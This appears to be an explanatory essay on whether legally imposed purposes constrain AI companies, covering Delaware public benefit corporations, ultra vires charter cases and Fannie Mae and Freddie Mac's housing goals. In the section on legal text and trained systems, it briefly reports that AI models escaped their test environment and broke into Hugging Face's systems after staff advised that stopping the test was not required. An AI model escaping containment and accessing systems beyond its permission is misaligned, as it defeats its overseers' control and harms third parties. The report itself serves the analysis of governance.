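# Whether purposes imposed by law constrain AI companies and their systems

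## What it means for a law to give a company a purpose

A company has a legal purpose when a binding document states what it exists to do. For most companies this statement is a formality, because the founders reserve the right to carry on any lawful business and the people in charge work for the owners' profit. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), are exceptions. Each has a legally binding founding document that includes benefiting humanity in its purpose. It is unsettled whether such statements change what the companies do or how their AI systems behave. In the nineteenth century, stated purposes limited the business that railway companies could enter.

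*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, links renewed interest in the subject to the risks of AI. Malicious users might use AI for terrorism or disinformation, and some observers expect systems that people cannot control. The founders of both companies doubted that the profit motive would limit these risks, so they gave their boards unusual freedom from investors. The money at stake has since grown. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", Ortutay reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

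### Corporations, charters and fiduciary duty

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person separate from its owners. It can own property and sign contracts, and it is liable for its own debts. Founders create one by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a US state. Most large American companies file in Delaware, wherever they do business, so Delaware's courts settle much of the country's company law. OpenAI filed its certificate on 8 December 2015 and later included it in its papers for California's charity register (OpenAI, 2017). Theheading describes a "non-stock corporation", meaning one without shareholders, and the text begins with the organisation's name and the address of its registered office. A certificate's purpose clause states what the organisation is for.

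In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the business and appoints the executives who run it. Directors therefore control other people's money, and the law places them under a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. Acting loyally means not using the position for their own ends, and acting carefully includes informing themselves before they decide. If they breach the duty, a court can cancel what they did or hold them financially liable.

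In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. A purpose clause has the most force when it changes those duties so that directors must serve a mission alongside the shareholders or ahead of them.

### Three ways a purpose becomes law

The state can dictate a company's purpose. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, notes that American corporate law dates from a time when most corporations were small and local and had one explicit purpose. A company chartered for one line of business had no power to enter another. Congress later did something similar nationally when it created companies such as the mortgage financier Fannie Mae and set their public mission by statute.

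The law can also give an organization benefits in return for keeping to a purpose, as it does when it exempts charities from tax. A charity's founders write its purpose themselves. Frazier likens OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit to a contract with California and Delaware. A charity that has taken the benefits cannot simply drop its purpose, and the attorney general, a state's chief law officer, can sue to enforce it.

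Finally, a firm can choose a purpose under a statute that permits but does not require one. The main American form is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people it affects and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The company chooses the wording. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's filings and found that its 2021 certificate gave the benefit as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit.

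Anthropic has described the resulting duty in two ways. In its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, it told investors that it is "required to balance" the three interests. On a page about its governance, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to do so and that the purpose gives the board "legal latitude". These descriptions are compatible because directors must weigh the interests, but the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each one. In practice, the duty therefore works largely as a permission.

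The purposes of today's AI companies rest on charity law and on the PBC statute. Anthropic chose its purpose. OpenAI began as a charity and now has a PBC controlled by its nonprofit. In October 2025, after a review of more than a year, Delaware's attorney general stated that she did not object to this structure (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). According to Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that follows the restructuring, she and California's attorney general had required OpenAI to write the charity's mission into the new company's certificate. This comes close to the state dictating a company's purpose, but the mission was OpenAI's own, and the officials had leverage because OpenAI had been a charity for ten years. They could not have made the same demand of an AI company with no charitable past.

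No US law assigns a purpose to AI developers as such, but something similar has been proposed. On 1 October, Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal called for a policy framework that would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the country (*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). She was still pitching it when Broadband Breakfast published *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) on 28 November. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out that any AI bill from the new Congress would also have to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation.

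### The default: value for shareholders

A dispute over craigslist, the classified-advertising site, shows most clearly what a company escapes by adopting a purpose. Craigslist was a for-profit Delaware corporation, but its managers ran it largely as a community service. Nearly all advertisements were free, and the only revenue came from job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, held most of the shares. A third shareholder pressed them for years to earn more from the site, and in 2004 he sold his 28.4% to the auction company eBay. Newmark and Buckmaster agreed to the sale, and each received $8 million of the $32 million that eBay paid.

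The contract left eBay free to compete, and in June 2007 it launched a rival site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster asked it to sell its stake. It refused, and on 1 January 2008 they used their control of the board to adopt three measures:

1. They staggered the directors' elections, so that eBay could no longer elect a director on its own.
2. They offered each shareholder one new share for every five over which it gave craigslist a right of first refusal, that is, a right to buy before anyone else. The two men accepted and eBay declined. Its stake fell to 24.9%, just under the 25% that it would have needed to elect one of three directors.
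3. They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which restricted eBay from buying more shares and in effect stopped it from selling its holding as a single block.

eBay sued. The two men defended the pill as a shield for craigslist's public-service mission after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. The head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, rejected this. On the facts, he found that they had acted to punish eBay for competing and had made no serious attempt to prove that the site's culture led to profit for shareholders. On the law, he held that directors who choose a for-profit form, and take millions from an investor, must promote the company's value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He added that the pill did not even fit its stated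 aim, since the two men could preserve the culture while they held control, whether or not eBay sold. He cancelled the pill and the share issue and let the staggered board stand.

The ruling is narrower than its most famous sentence suggests. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for anything, and he accepted that its majority owners could go on running it as they liked. He judged the poison pill under a strict test that Delaware courts reserve for defensive measures, which requires directors to prove that they pursued a proper corporate aim by reasonable means. Most board decisions fall under the much more lenient business judgment rule. A court applying that rule will not second-guess a rational judgment that a gift to charity, higher wages or a particular corporate culture will eventually benefit shareholders. The craigslist directors lost because they openly disclaimed that goal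 while a shareholder objected. Chandler remarked that if they had been the only owners affected, there would have been nobody to complain.

An ordinary company can therefore spend heavily on safety, or hold back a product, as long as its directors can honestly say that caution will eventually pay off. A legal purpose makes the most difference when they cannot honestly say this. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022. The directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

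Commercial pressure can push a company to put profit first even where the law does not require it. *Amoral Drift* takes its title from a theory of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, in which a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise profits by harmful means. A shareholder with a tiny stake knows that one vote will not decide the matter, feels no responsibility for the result and accepts the offer, even if he would rather the company avoided the harm. Boards foresee this and adopt the harmful strategy themselves to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales propose to protect boards from shareholders. *Amoral Drift* objects that AI companies depend just as much on scarce engineers and on large technology firms that supply computing power, and that both groups hold stakes in future profits. A purpose that frees directors from shareholders does not remove the pressure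 from these groups.

### From legal text to trained system

A purpose stated in a company's certificate of incorporation has to pass through several steps to affect how an AI model behaves, and it can fail at each. The text has to bind the board, the board has to steer the managers, and the managers' decisions have to shape the product. If the product is a trained model, it then has to behave as its developers intended. Railways had no equivalent of this last step. Developers train a model on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can act in ways that none of them chose.

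Even a board's control over management is weak. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects some of the directors, but Gadinis observed that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions. If they disagree with management, they have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and they may be unable to remove a majority.

Under the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. In a review of the company's first months under the agreement, Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee's chair testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. So the purpose, or at least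 the procedures built on it, played a part in decisions about products.

The same review describes a failure further along. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a running test, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". In July the company disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The directors' duty was in force throughout. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard of the earlier warnings, so it is hard to say where the process failed. The legal text is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security".

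### Five questions for every case

A railway charter and an AI company's certificate have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who set the purpose? A firm cannot easily rewrite what a legislature imposed. Founders who drafted their own clause may be able to redraft it.
2. How precise is it? A judge can tell whether a railway company has gone into another trade. It is much harder to tell whether releasing a model serves humanity in the long run.
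3. Who can enforce it? Only someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, can take a breach to court. For a charity that is chiefly the attorney general; for a company it is usually a shareholder, who may have no wish to see the purpose win. The public that is meant to benefit seldom has standing at all.
4. How can the firm leave it? It might amend its certificate, convert to another legal form or sell itself to a buyer with other plans. Lawyers call a device that blocks such exits a mission lock.
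5. Did it ever change a costly decision? This is the hardest to answer, because a company may do the right thing for commercial reasons and credit its mission afterwards. The telling cases are those in which profit and purpose pointed in different directions.

Craigslist had a vague public-service mission that no court would enforce, and the two men who held it could have abandoned it at any time. For years they still turned away advertisers and gave most listings away, which cost the company money. They could do this because they believed in the mission and owned a majority of the shares. When an AI company makes a sacrifice that matches its stated purpose, its founders may likewise have made it without any help from the law. The legal clause made a difference only if they would have chosen differently without it.

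## Company charters that limited what a business could do

For much of the nineteenth century, Americans who wanted to form a corporation needed their state legislature to pass an act creating it. This act, called a special charter, was written for one company and one line of business. Pollman (2021), in *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*, describes these charters as a collaboration in which private promoters asked for what they wanted and legislators decided whether to grant it and on what terms. Most business corporations that states chartered before 1800 built canals, turnpikes and bridges or supplied other local services. To attract private money, legislatures often gave them a monopoly, the right to set tolls or the power to take land.

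Lawyers saw these privileges as granted in exchange for public benefit. *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026) quotes an 1832 treatise by Joseph Angell and Samuel Ames, who called that benefit "a sufficient consideration", the legal term for something of value given in return. It also cites the historian Eric Hilt's caution that some early corporations were simply manufacturers. Albany's legislators still described manufacturing as a public purpose in an 1809 charter, which praised the "laudable purposes" of a textile company formed to make more cloth.

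A narrow purpose also suited many investors. As Pollman explains, the merchants and farmers who bought shares in a local company were often its customers. They wanted the service more than the dividends, and a specific purpose clause helped prevent someone from taking over the company and raising prices or closing it.

Courts enforced these limits through two legal doctrines. An act outside the charter was ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers", and a court could stop it or treat it as void. The state could also bring a suit called quo warranto ("by what warrant"), asking a court to end or limit a corporation that had misused its charter. Mokhiber's *Rotten to the Core* gives the example of a company chartered to build a canal that decides to sell hot dogs instead. A shareholder or the attorney general could make the company stop selling them.

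### A contract that no shareholder could approve

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, gave the strictest statement of the ultra vires rule in *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875). The company's founders, rather than a legislature, had written its objects clause, or purpose clause. The clause was part of the memorandum of association, the British counterpart of a certificate of incorporation, which founders registered to create a company under the Companies Act 1862.

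Ashbury's clause allowed it to make, sell and hire out railway carriages and other railway equipment. It could also act as "mechanical engineers and general contractors", deal in mines and land, and trade in materials such as timber and coal. Its directors bought a concession to build a railway from Antwerp to Tournai in Belgium, and agreed to finance Riche, the contractor who would build it. The company later repudiated the agreement, and Riche sued.

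Riche's best textual argument rested on the phrase "general contractors". Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, read it together with the words beside it, so that it covered only the sort of contracts mechanical engineers make. He reasoned that the phrase on its own would have let the company do anything, including selling marine insurance. The clause therefore covered making equipment for railways but not building a railway.

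Riche also argued that the shareholders had approved the deal afterwards. The company's articles, its internal rules, did allow it to extend its business by special resolution. The shareholders' approval would have been enough if the directors had only exceeded their own authority, because a company can adopt a contract that it had the power to make. But the Act of 1862 didn't let a company change its objects, and internal rules could not override an Act of Parliament. Cairns held that the contract was void from the start, and that it would have been void even if every shareholder had agreed to it, because they would have been trying to do what Parliament had forbidden.

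The rule protected people who had relied on the company's public memorandum when dealing with it, in particular creditors and later buyers of its shares. It disadvantaged Riche, because the law presumed that he had read the memorandum, and he would also have had to guess how judges would interpret it. In 1890 Parliament relaxed the rule by letting companies alter their objects with a court's approval.

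### The sleeping-car lease

American courts reached the same result but put more emphasis on the public. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Transportation Co. v. Pullman's Palace Car Co.* (1891). Central Transportation was a Pennsylvania company whose 1862 certificate stated its purpose as carrying passengers in railway cars built under four named patents. In February 1870 the state legislature extended the company's existence by 99 years and allowed it to contract for the "leasing or hiring and transfer" of its cars and other personal property. Eight days later Central leased practically everything it had to its competitor Pullman for 99 years, at $264,000 a year. Pullman received 119 sleeping cars, contracts with sixteen railroads and all the patents. Central promised to stay out of the sleeping-car business during the lease.

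Pullman ran the business for sixteen years, then declared the lease void and handed back the cars. When Central sued for $198,000 in unpaid rent, Pullman argued that Central had lacked the power to make the lease.

Central replied that the act of 1870 had authorised the lease, that Central was an ordinary manufacturer with no special duty to the public, and that only the state could complain if it had neglected its charter. The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It read the act as confirming Central's right to hire out cars in its normal trade, not as permission to give the trade up. The Court explained that judges read an ambiguous charter against the company because promoters usually draft the wording, and it applied this rule "with peculiar force" to certificates that founders file without official scrutiny. Central's stated purpose was to carry passengers, so it owed the public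 that service, but under the lease it would have existed only to collect payment "for not performing its duties".

The justices gave three grounds for holding such contracts void. Anyone dealing with a corporation must take notice of its legal limits, shareholders should not bear risks they never accepted, and "above all" the public has an interest in corporations keeping within their powers. They cited *Ashbury* with approval and agreed that neither side could ratify the contract or make it valid by performing it. Central could still sue for the return of its property or the value of that property, but not for the rent. It did so, and in 1898 the Court limited the award accordingly.

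The decision expressed concern for the public but did little for travellers. The lease had openly aimed to end competition between the two companies, and it did so for sixteen years without any official challenging it. The question reached a court only because Pullman no longer wanted to pay, and the doctrine let it escape its own bargain. The justices relied on an 1858 case with a similar outcome. Two Indiana railroads had bought a steamboat to run on the Ohio River, which their charters did not allow, and so they escaped liability on the promissory note they had given for it.

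### Quo warranto against the trusts

A state could enforce a charter without waiting for a contract dispute. The New York Superior Court's *Lorillard v. Clyde* (1891) quotes Justice Joseph Story, who called forfeiture for misuse "a tacit condition" of a private corporation's existence. States could use quo warranto, a suit challenging a company's right to its charter, to punish inaction as well as misuse. In *People v. Buffalo Stone & Cement Co.* (1892), New York's highest court recalled an older ruling against a turnpike company that had not built its road as its act required. That failure was enough for forfeiture, even without a bad motive.

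By the late 1880s the main targets were trusts. Corporations generally had no power to own shares in one another, so competitors who wanted to combine used trustees instead. Each company's shareholders transferred their shares to the same trustees and received certificates entitling them to part of the pooled profits. The trustees could then choose every company's directors. Only the shareholders had signed, so on paper the companies themselves had done nothing.

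New York's attorney general tested this arrangement by suing the North River Sugar Refining Company, one member of the Sugar Trust. The trial judge ruled that the acts were the company's own and that they justified forfeiture (New York Supreme Court's *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.*, 1889). A newspaper cable from January 1889, *American Trade Trusts*, described the ruling as "a death blow" to the system.

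In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.* (1890), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the company's dissolution. Judge Finch called the penalty "corporate death" and required grave cause for it, which he found in the company's surrender of its independence. He reasoned that when everyone who makes up a corporation acts together to hand over control of it, the corporation has acted, whatever its records show. The company had in effect joined a partnership of corporations, which the law did not permit. Because that ground decided the case, he did not rule on whether the trust was an unlawful monopoly.

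Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, brought a similar suit against the Standard Oil Company, the Ohio corporation at the centre of John D. Rockefeller's oil trust. Ida Tarbell's history of the company, in a chapter that The Observatory has republished as *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, recounts how the businessman Marcus Hanna and others tried to persuade Watson to drop the suit. He persisted, and in *State v. Standard Oil Co.* (1892) the Ohio Supreme Court held that the company was in substance a party to the trust agreement and had no power to be one. The court ordered the company to stop taking part in the trust but refused to forfeit its charter, because Ohio law gave the state only five years to seek that penalty and the agreement dated from 1882.

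Neither ruling broke up the business involved. In 1891 the sugar refiners reorganised as the American Sugar Refining Company, a New Jersey corporation, and the next year it bought its main rivals in Philadelphia. By then it controlled nearly all the sugar refining in the country. Standard Oil's trustees said they would wind up the trust, but this took years, and the same small group kept control of the separate companies. In 1899 the group put them under Standard Oil of New Jersey, which the US Supreme Court broke up in 1911 under federal antitrust law.

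New Jersey attracted these businesses because in 1888 and 1889 its legislature began letting corporations own shares in other corporations, so a single company could lawfully do what the trustees had done. New York and Ohio could dissolve corporations they had created but could not annul a New Jersey charter. Businesses that reorganised at home took a greater risk. The whisky trust became an Illinois corporation that owned its distilleries outright, and in 1895 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a quo warranto judgment against it in *Distilling & Cattle Feeding Co. v. People ex rel. Moloney*.

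### Four ways around a purpose clause

Well before these cases, companies and their lawyers had started to loosen the limits in charters, and judges helped them. No charter can list everything a business needs to do, so courts allowed acts that were incidental to the stated purpose. The House of Lords took this approach in 1880, only five years after *Ashbury*, and the US Supreme Court did the same in *Union Pacific R'y Co. v. Chicago &c. R'y Co.* (1896). Union Pacific had agreed to share its bridge over the Missouri and some of its tracks with another railroad for 999 years, then tried to back out. The Court held it to the agreement because the contract was not foreign to the company's purposes and because Union Pacific, unlike Central Transportation, could still run its own trains. Allowing incidental acts was sensible, but it meant that judges had to decide where a charter's limits lay.

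Drafters' cruder solution was to list every business they could imagine. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), the House of Lords considered a rubber company's agreement to take shares in an oil company. The rubber company's objects clause had some thirty paragraphs covering almost any kind of trade, and under its final sentence, each paragraph was to be treated as a separate object. This was meant to stop courts from reading a wide phrase narrowly because of the words around it, as Cairns had done in *Ashbury*. Lord Wrenbury complained that such clauses served "to bury beneath a mass of words the real object". The judges disliked the clause but upheld the transaction because the registrar had accepted the document.

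Competition between American states gave companies a third option, incorporating in a state with looser rules. New Jersey earned large fees from companies that did most of their business elsewhere. Delaware copied much of New Jersey's corporate law in 1899. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, companies reincorporated in Delaware, where many of their successors remain.

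Legislatures also stopped requiring companies to state a specific purpose. Special charters had become a source of corruption, because politicians could sell or trade privileges that a rival company could not get. States responded with general incorporation laws, under which anyone who met standard conditions could file a certificate. In Pollman's account, these laws used broad wording quite early. Connecticut's 1837 act listed manufacturing, mining and quarrying and then added "any other lawful business". Pennsylvania's 1836 act, by contrast, allowed the governor to withhold approval if he doubted that an enterprise was lawful. By 1875 general laws tended to cover all lawful businesses, with exceptions mainly for railroads and banks.

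A powerful company could get around the limits in its charter. The Pennsylvania Railroad's charter confined it to railway transport within the state. The railroad spent years building political influence there, then persuaded the legislature to charter a holding company for general business purposes, which it used to buy lines elsewhere.

### What survives in Delaware

Delaware still requires every corporation to state a purpose. Under section 102(a)(3) of its General Corporation Law, a company can meet this requirement by stating that it may engage in "any lawful act or activity", which covers everything lawful unless the certificate expressly limits it. Founders can still choose a narrow clause, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Duality of Corporate Purpose* points out, but few for-profit companies do.

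Section 124 reverses the rule in *Ashbury*. A company's lack of power no longer makes its contract or transfer of property invalid. The point can come up in only three kinds of lawsuit:

- A stockholder can ask a court to stop the unauthorised act. If the act is part of a contract, the court can set the contract aside only when everyone who signed it is before the court and the result would be fair. It can compensate them for their losses but not for the profits they expected.
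- The company, or stockholders acting on its behalf, can seek damages from the directors or officers responsible.
- The attorney general can sue to stop the unauthorised business or to dissolve the company.

Under this rule, Ashbury could not have used its own objects clause as a defence against Riche, and Pullman could not have used Central's charter to avoid paying the rent.

Section 284 preserves the substance of quo warranto by letting the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. Neither section gives customers, employees or the wider public a right to sue.

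These provisions offer little help to someone who wants to enforce a modern public benefit clause, because ultra vires only stops a company from exceeding its powers and does not make it pursue a goal. If a PBC's certificate commits it to benefiting humanity but also allows any lawful activity, releasing a reckless product may violate the commitment and still be within the company's powers. By contrast, a clause forbidding an AI company to release a model without approval from a named committee would give a stockholder or the attorney general a definite limit to enforce under section 124.

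The word "lawful" still sets one limit for every company. In "Ultra Vires Lives!" (2001), Kent Greenfield, a law professor at Boston College, argues that a state charters corporations only for lawful ends, so an illegal act is beyond a company's powers even when it is profitable. On this view, a shareholder could sue to stop the act without showing that it would lose the company money. BC Law Magazine traces the idea to an unsuccessful lawsuit, which led Greenfield to study how hard it is to hold companies accountable for misdeeds abroad. Mokhiber presents the argument as a reply to scholars at Chicago who taught that managers should break the law when doing so is profitable.

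Courts have imposed a similar limit through directors' fiduciary duty. Pollman explains that directors breach this duty if they knowingly break the law, even for the shareholders' benefit, or if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's compliance. Delaware judges have recently allowed claims of this kind over food safety and clinical trials. However, the duty depends on other laws to define what is illegal, so it gives a company another reason to obey a safety statute but no reason to be careful where there isn't one.

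### Why the limits failed

One explanation is that the old doctrine deserved to be abandoned. It punished suppliers who had done their work, rewarded companies that regretted their bargains, and made it risky to enter a new line of business. Pollman adds that later investors, who bought shares for profit, cared less than the farmers and merchants had about which service the company provided, and wanted it to pursue opportunities. The other explanation is that the limits failed because companies could choose whose law governed them. Greenwood (2005), a law professor, argues in a draft paper that corporate managers pick the law that is supposed to control them, and that citizens have effectively no say.

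The dates support the first explanation, at least for the purpose clause. Connecticut had its broad wording half a century before New Jersey began trying to attract the trusts, and by 1875 such wording was common. The doctrine also declined in Britain, where companies could not choose between rival state legislatures. It was weakened first by clauses like the one in *Cotman* and then by legislation. Since the Companies Act 2006, a British company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles limit them, and even then the limits do not invalidate its contracts with outsiders.

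Still, harm to trading partners only partly explains why states gave up specific purposes. Section 124 protects someone like Riche and keeps the limit, by letting shareholders and the attorney general enforce it against the company. States could have combined that protection with specific purposes. They gave up specific purposes because businesses wanted flexibility and special charters had led to corruption, reasons that have little to do with innocent suppliers.

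Greenwood's explanation fits quo warranto much better. The attorneys general of New York and Ohio won cases against some of the richest businesses in the country on the ground that their companies had exceeded their powers. The courts did not find the limits unworkable, but the owners then obtained the powers they lacked from another state, so victories at home had little effect. A corporation created by Congress, such as Fannie Mae, cannot get broader powers from a state in this way. A compulsory federal charter would likewise prevent AI companies from escaping their limits by rechartering elsewhere within the United States.

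## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a public mission set by Congress

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders. Congress created both companies and wrote their purposes into statute, but private investors came to own them. They are the closest modern example of lawmakers dictating a purpose to large investor-owned firms. Unlike any railway company, they also had numerical targets for their mission from 1993, and a government department checked the results.

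A bank that lends money for a house may wait thirty years to be fully repaid. If it sells the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, it gets cash at once and can lend again. This trade in existing loans is called the secondary mortgage market. The two companies pool the loans they buy and sell investors securities that pay out as the borrowers repay. They guarantee those payments for a fee, so they bear the loss when a borrower defaults. They also keep some loans and securities as investments, which they buy with borrowed money.

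Fannie Mae says it began in 1938 as a federal agency that bought government-insured mortgages. Congress moved it into private ownership in 1968 and created Freddie Mac in 1970. Freddie Mac's shares began trading publicly in 1989.

### What Congress asked for and what it gave

The purposes Congress declared for Fannie Mae, in the U.S. Code's *National Mortgage Associations* (2023), mostly concern keeping the mortgage market working. Freddie Mac's annual report to Congress and its regulator, *Opening Doors for America's Families* (2004), lists four very similar purposes. The company must keep the secondary market stable, respond to private capital markets, help bring investors' money into housing, and promote access to mortgages throughout the country, including inner cities and rural areas.

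The third purpose covers loans for low- and moderate-income families, and Fannie Mae's statute adds that the return on them "may be less than the return earned on other activities". A Fannie Mae director could therefore cite an Act of Congress to justify accepting a lower profit on some loans, a permission the directors of craigslist did not have. This provision did not specify how many such loans the company had to buy or how much profit it had to give up.

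In return the companies got privileges that no competitor had. They paid no state or local income tax, did not have to register their securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and could each borrow up to $2.25 billion from the Treasury. The most valuable privilege appeared in no statute. As Bhutta (2009), in *GSE Activity and Mortgage Supply in Lower-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*, explains, investors believed that the government stood behind the companies, so they could borrow almost as cheaply as the government itself. ("GSE" stands for government-sponsored enterprise.)

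Congress also confined them to one business. They may not lend directly to home buyers or buy loans above a size limit, and they needed approval for new programmes. Only Congress could change their charters, so they had strong reason to seek its favour.

### Turning the mission into numbers

Until the early 1990s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) could only "encourage" the companies to buy mortgages in low-income markets, according to *GSE Reform*, a critique from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A 1992 law, the Federal Housing Enterprises Financial Safety and Soundness Act, told HUD to set three annual housing goals. Each goal was a minimum share of the homes a company financed that year, and one home could count towards all three.

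| Goal | Homes that qualified | 1997–2000 | 2001–2004 | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low- and moderate-income | Affordable to families with no more than the area's median income | 42% | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| Underserved areas | In lower-income neighbourhoods, or in those with many minority residents and modest incomes | 24% | 31% | 37% | 39% |
| Special affordable | Affordable to very low-income families, or to low-income families in low-income areas | 14% | 20% | 22% | 27% |

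The companies' purchases moved in the intended direction early on. In 1993, 34.2% of the homes Fannie Mae financed met the low- and moderate-income definition, and a year later 44.8% did, according to figures in *Regression Discontinuity Estimates of the Effects of the GSE Act of 1992* (2009). Freddie Mac's share rose from 29.7% to 37.4%. The goals cannot explain the whole increase, because 1993 was a boom year for refinancing. Better-off homeowners rush to replace their mortgages when interest rates fall, which lowers the share of loans going to everyone else. That share would have risen after the boom even without the goals.

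The companies reported their purchases loan by loan, and HUD calculated the official scores. A company that missed a goal it could feasibly have met had to submit a housing plan explaining how it would improve. It risked fines only if it then failed to submit the plan or carry it out. Bhutta suggests the penalties that mattered were bad publicity and, eventually, the loss of support in Congress.

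### How Freddie Mac passed in 2003

Low interest rates set off another refinancing boom in 2003, which made it hard for Freddie Mac to reach its 50% low- and moderate-income goal. *Summary of Freddie Mac Mortgage Purchases* (2023), published online by the companies' current regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), contains the official tables, which show each step of the scoring. After adjustments for missing data, the total was 5,479,151 homes.

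| Step | Homes credited | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Homes that met the definition | 2,459,511 | 44.9% |
| A second credit for some homes in owner-occupied buildings of two to four units | 64,000 | 46.1% |
| A second credit for homes in apartment buildings of 5 to 50 units | 155,311 | 48.9% |
| An extra 0.35 credit for each home in larger apartment buildings | 122,226 | 51.1% |

Without extra credit from HUD, Freddie Mac would have fallen about 280,000 homes short of its affordable housing goal. HUD gave the credit for kinds of rental housing that it thought Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac neglected. Freddie Mac told Congress that 51.1% of the homes it financed were affordable to low- and moderate-income families, but that figure included the extra credit. The actual share was about 45%.

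The extra credits also gave the company a strong reason to seek loans on small apartment buildings, because nine in ten of the homes in them qualified and each of those counted twice. In autumn 2003 Freddie Mac made a deal with Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank, covering $6 billion of apartment loans that the bank already held. Most of the buildings had 5 to 50 units, according to *Major Funding Swap Leaves Freddie Mac With $6B Mortgage Portfolio* (2003), a trade-press report. Freddie Mac turned the loans into securities and paid the bank $100 million in fees. National Mortgage News' *MF Mega-Deals OK Under AH Goals* reported that the bank could take the loans back at any time and in effect kept control of them.

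This one deal almost certainly decided the result. Freddie Mac bought $6.2 billion of loans on buildings of that size that year. Based on the official tables, it would have dropped below 50% if it had lost little more than a quarter of those purchases. Yet the tenants already had their homes and the landlords already had their mortgages. A genuine sale would at least have given the bank cash for new lending, but a swap that the bank could reverse provided little.

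In its review of the year-end deals, HUD (2004) acknowledged that the benefit to the market might be "transitory", but it counted the deals because they met the regulations' definition of a mortgage purchase. It also found that Freddie Mac had counted some homes in both 2001 and 2002. Without those homes, Freddie Mac missed its 2002 underserved areas goal by 90 homes. HUD did not require a housing plan, since Freddie Mac had comfortably passed the same goal in 2003. For later years, HUD required the companies to keep such loans for at least one year. Freddie Mac's chief executive, Richard Syron, said he would prefer to avoid such deals but that it was hard to promise never to do another.

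In a sense, the mission changed a costly decision here, because Freddie Mac spent $100 million that it probably would not have spent without the goal. But the money bought credits towards a score and paid for hardly any housing.

### Whether the goals changed lending

A company can also meet a percentage goal by buying fewer of the loans that don't count, or by buying loans that another investor would have bought. To learn whether the goals produced new mortgages, a researcher has to estimate what lenders would have done without them. Neil Bhutta, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, used a method called regression discontinuity, which relied on the income cutoff in the underserved areas goal. A census tract, a small district representing a neighbourhood, qualified if its median family income was at most 90% of the median for its metropolitan area. A tract at 89% should be much like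 one at 91%, except that only loans in the first counted towards the goal, so if lending jumps at the cutoff, the goal is probably the cause.

Bhutta compared about 2,200 tracts within two percentage points of the line from 1997 to 2002, adjusting for housing, population and earlier lending. The two companies bought about 4% more loans in the qualifying tracts. Lenders made about 3.4% more loans of the kind the companies could buy, or roughly 23 extra loans per tract over the six years. He found no sign that these replaced government-insured or subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit). If the effect was confined to tracts just below the line, the goal produced about 25,000 loans over the six years. If it was equally strong in all tracts with incomes between 70% and 90% of the metropolitan median, the goal produced about 160,000 of the 4.7 million loans made there.

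Even these figures may be too high. The companies had a reason to buy fewer mortgages in tracts just above the line, which would widen the gap without helping anyone below it. The estimates are also somewhat noisy, as Bhutta found a similar jump at one income level where no rule applied.

In 2005 HUD raised the goal sharply and used newer census data to update the list of qualifying tracts. Bhutta found an increase in purchases of nearly 6%, but only in tracts whose incomes had fallen just below the cutoff. The effect faded in tracts whose incomes had fallen further. He explains that the companies expanded in stable neighbourhoods, where it cost them least, although the law's supporters cared most about declining ones. The companies could do this because the rule treated both kinds of neighbourhood alike.

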